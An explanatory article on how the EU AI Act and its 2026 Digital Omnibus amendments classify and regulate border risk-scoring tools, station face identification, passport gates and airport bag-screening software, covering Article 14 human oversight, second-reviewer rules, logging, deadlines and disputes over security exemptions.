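Machine-safety rules deal mainly with robots that could injure someone, but many screening systems do harm through decisions about people. The EU's main law on such systems is the AI Act of 2024, which places its strictest duties, including human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. Those duties do not apply yet, and some of the most common screening systems will never come under them directly.

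The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also moved AI requirements for robots into the Machinery Regulation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's text with the changes marked.

The Act bans a few uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it does a job listed in Annex III, such as assessing asylum applications. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that is covered by a law listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment before sale. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it.

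### A border risk-assessment tool

Suppose a border agency buys software that scores travellers, before they arrive, on how likely they are to overstay. The software is high-risk because Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess the security, health or irregular-migration risk of someone who intends to enter a member state.

Providers can take some systems out of the high-risk class by documenting that they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Providers cannot do this for a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. A tool that scores travellers by nationality, age and travel history profiles them, so it stays high-risk even if officers give the score little weight.

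The Act bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits, so some versions of the tool would be illegal. A score that predicts overstaying probably falls outside this ban, but the boundary is less clear in countries where illegal entry is a crime.

The provider will assess its own compliance. Among the systems in Annex III, only the biometric ones can currently need an outside assessor.

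### Face identification in a station

Using cameras to compare the faces of people walking through a railway station with a watchlist counts as remote biometric identification under the Act. The rules depend on who does it and when.

Police may not use real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes on a fixed list, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. Even then, national law must allow it, and a court or independent authority must authorise each use. In an emergency the police can start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. The authorisation must limit the time, the place and the people sought, so the police can't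 leave the system running in case someone of interest walks by.

The Act treats searching recorded footage as high-risk but doesn't ban it. To look for a particular suspect, police must request authorisation within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation to first identify a suspect from facts linked to the crime.

The ban covers a railway company that runs the cameras to do police work on the authorities' behalf, but not one that runs them for its own purposes. A system used for the company's own purposes would be high-risk, and data-protection law already prohibits most identification of this kind without consent.

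Under the Act, a station counts as a public place even if people need a ticket to enter. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, excludes border-control areas such as passport halls. A border agency could therefore use live face identification there without breaching the ban on its use in public places, though the system would still be high-risk.

### A passport gate

A passport gate that only compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph is almost certainly not high-risk under the Act. Annex III excludes biometric systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, and its section on borders also excludes the verification of travel documents. Data-protection law still applies.

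A software change could alter that. If the gate searched a gallery of stored faces, as the Touchless ID gates in Newark do, it would be identifying the traveller, which is high-risk at a border. It is less clear whether this would be high-risk at an airport security checkpoint, which is not border control. The Act's definition of remote identification also covers only people who are not actively involved, whereas a passenger at a gate stops and looks at the camera. Searching a gallery makes false matches more likely in both places, so it is odd that the risk class could depend on whether the gate is at a border or a security checkpoint.

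Annex III has other gaps. A gun detector like Baltimore County's would probably not count as high-risk in a European school. The education section covers admissions, marking and cheating in exams, but not weapons. Another section covers AI that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities. That might include a detector connected directly to police dispatch, but probably not one that only alerts staff.

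### Airport bag-screening software

Bag-screening software does not appear in Annex III, because that list covers decisions about people. It could be high-risk through Annex I, which includes the EU's aviation security law. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, so software for convenience or efficiency no longer counts unless its failure would endanger people. Software that detects weapons in place of a human screener seems to meet the new definition, and it must pass an independent test before airports use it.

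However, being high-risk changes very little for this software. The Act's duties apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and toys. Aviation security is in Section B, along with cars, trains and, since July, machinery, where the Act's requirements on oversight, accuracy and logging do not apply directly. The European Union expects equivalent requirements to be added to each sector's laws "in due course".

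A single clause connects the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation security. The European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on approving and using AI security equipment, which is a weaker duty than having to include them. The clause has applied since 27 July 2026, more than three years after the Commission first allowed software to replace screeners, and it sets no deadline for new rules. For machinery, the Commission does have a deadline, and its new requirements must also reflect the Act's rules on incident reporting, which the aviation clause leaves out.

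A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that aviation already has government test centres and standards, which most AI products lack, and a second approval system could conflict with the first. But the aviation standards are secret, so the public may be unable to check whether the Commission has followed the clause.

The Omnibus also lets member states permit trials of Section B systems in real conditions, provided they first notify the Commission of the framework for the trials. These trials could produce some of the evidence from working airports that the European laboratory test does not.

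### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency known as automation bias
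- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14's duty on automation bias is limited. An officer who knows about the bias can still give in to it, and the article does not require anyone to measure how often officers accept a wrong score. An agency could measure this by inserting cases with deliberately wrong scores.

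A stop button is of little use if the agency no longer has enough officers to assess travellers without the tool, but the Act mentions backup plans only as one possible way to make a system robust.

The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 does not require them to be in the same place as the system, so remote supervision can satisfy it. It also does not limit how many systems one person oversees or set a deadline for responding. The requirement for support is the best protection against overloading overseers. An officer who has to leave the monitoring desk to manage passengers, as some did at Britain's passport gates, arguably lacks the necessary support. But Article 14 would not cover a simple passport gate even in the EU, because such a gate is not high-risk.

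Alarm-only viewing is harder to reconcile with Article 14. Suppose the border tool scores a million travellers and flags 3% of them. Officers can override any of the 30,000 flags, but they never consider the other 970,000 people individually. They are also unlikely to notice if a malfunction makes the tool flag too few people.

A provider could argue, probably correctly, that Article 14 requires oversight of the system rather than a review of every output, since checking everything would defeat the purpose of most high-risk systems. Having officers view only flagged cases could then comply if they could open any unflagged case, regularly tested the tool with invented travellers it should flag, and could return to full checks. Without those measures, it is hard to see how anyone would oversee the cases the tool misses.

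Article 14's human oversight requirements will apply to cabin bag screening only through future aviation rules. If the Commission takes the requirements seriously, those rules could require airports to have screeners view a random sample of the images that raised no alarm.

### Two people for a face match

As an extra safeguard for remote biometric identification, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. A recital adds that one of them can be the system's operator and that it can be enough for the system to record both checks automatically.

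A second check can remove many errors. If a station's cameras produced 50 false matches a day, one reviewer with the Australian passport officers' 14% error rate would wrongly confirm about seven of them. Two such reviewers working independently would both confirm only about one. Real reviewers would do worse, because the software selects people who look alike, and both reviewers are likely to make mistakes on the same faces. The second reviewer should at least not see the first one's answer.

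The rule also means that more wanted people will be missed. If each reviewer correctly confirms 90% of genuine matches, two independent reviewers will both confirm only 81%.

The second-reviewer rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Data-protection law rules out most private uses of remote identification, so police and border agencies are likely to be its main users, and the exception could cover most of the cases the rule was written for. Even without a second reviewer, police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the match alone.

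### Accuracy, logs, incidents and rights

Providers must test a high-risk system before sale against measures and thresholds they have set in advance. They must also state its accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so a border tool that is right 70% of the time could comply if that level is "appropriate" for its purpose, and the Act leaves much of that judgement to the provider.

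The system must record events automatically, and whoever controls the logs must keep them for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the logs must show when the system was in use, which database it searched, which image led to each match and who verified the match. These details would help someone contest a wrongful stop, but an investigator studying missed suspects would get no help from them because the minimum record covers only the images that matched.

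If a high-risk system contributes to a serious incident, the provider must report it within 15 days, or within 10 if someone dies. Serious incidents include serious harm to health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a wrongful arrest after a false match could qualify even if nobody is injured. It is less clear whether a provider must report an attack by someone the system failed to recognise, if the miss was within the error rate the provider had declared.

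Before first using a system listed in Annex III, most public bodies must assess how it could affect fundamental rights. They must identify who is likely to be affected and what could harm them, and describe how oversight will work and how people can complain. The public body sends the results to the national authority that enforces the Act, but does not have to publish them. Airports do not need to carry out this assessment for bag-screening software because it is not in Annex III.

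Deployers must generally tell people when an Annex III system helps make a decision about them, with separate rules for police. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, people can also complain to the enforcement authority and obtain an explanation of an individual decision. These rights would give a wrongly flagged traveller more recourse than most of iBorderCtrl's volunteers had.

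### What applies now

The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market get longer:

| System | Class | When direct duties start | If it is already on the market by then |
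|---|---|---|---|
| Border risk-assessment tool | High-risk | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030, or sooner if its design changes significantly |
| Live face identification by police | Banned, with exceptions | The ban began on 2 February 2025 | No extra time for the ban |
| Other remote face identification | High-risk | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030 for public authorities; for private users, only after a significant design change |
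| Passport gate that only verifies identity | Not high-risk | No high-risk duties | Not applicable |
| Airport bag-screening software | Probably high-risk through Annex I | No date; depends on aviation rules | Depends on aviation rules |

The extra time applies to each type of system rather than each copy. A provider that sells one copy of a border tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements, although public authorities and their suppliers must still comply by August 2030. AI components of the EU's large migration and border databases must comply by the end of 2030 if they are in place before August 2027.

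The bans already apply, and breaking them can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers and deployers must support AI training for their staff, but the Omnibus removed their duty to ensure that staff have sufficient knowledge.

The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out. People must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. This duty could cover a control-room agent that speaks to someone through a loudspeaker, but systems authorised by law to detect crime are exempt.

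The article on incident reporting was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems do not start until December 2027, so providers probably have nothing to report before then.

US federal rules on "high-impact" AI took effect sooner. In April 2025 the White House budget office gave federal agencies a year to introduce minimum safeguards for AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained human overseers and a way to appeal, plus a fail-safe where practicable. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The rules bind agencies such as TSA, but not the companies that sell the systems or the local school districts that buy gun detectors, and they exempt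 national security systems. Because they are executive policy, a later administration can withdraw them without Congress.

### The dispute over security exemptions

Rights groups, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, argue that the Act protects people least where the state has most power over them. It doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security. Public authorities must register most high-risk systems in a public database, but police and border agencies register theirs in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Entries in that section omit the description of the system's data and logic. In exceptional cases, an enforcement authority can let an agency start using a system for public security before its assessment is complete.

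During the negotiations, governments argued that police must be able to keep operational data confidential. Someone who knew which data a border tool used could change their travel plans to get a better score. Authorities also argue that a mandatory second check could delay urgent action and take staff away from other work.

The case for keeping thresholds and watchlists secret is strong, but the case for hiding a system's existence is much weaker. Knowing a tool's name, its purpose and the agency that uses it tells travellers little about how to evade it, but without those facts they may not know there is a decision to challenge. Whether to require double checks is best decided separately for each use. Waiting for a second reviewer does little harm when police are searching last week's footage, but a one-minute delay could matter during an attack.

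In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect of them. Research on monitoring reliable machines supports this conclusion. Green also warns that requiring human oversight can make a flawed system seem acceptable and shift the blame to the person overseeing it.

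Green's objection applies to Article 14 because a provider can supply a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button without showing that anyone catches errors with them. Green proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it. For the border tool, that would mean giving officers cases with known answers and comparing their decisions with and without the score. If they made as many mistakes as the tool did alone, the agency could not count their presence as a safeguard.
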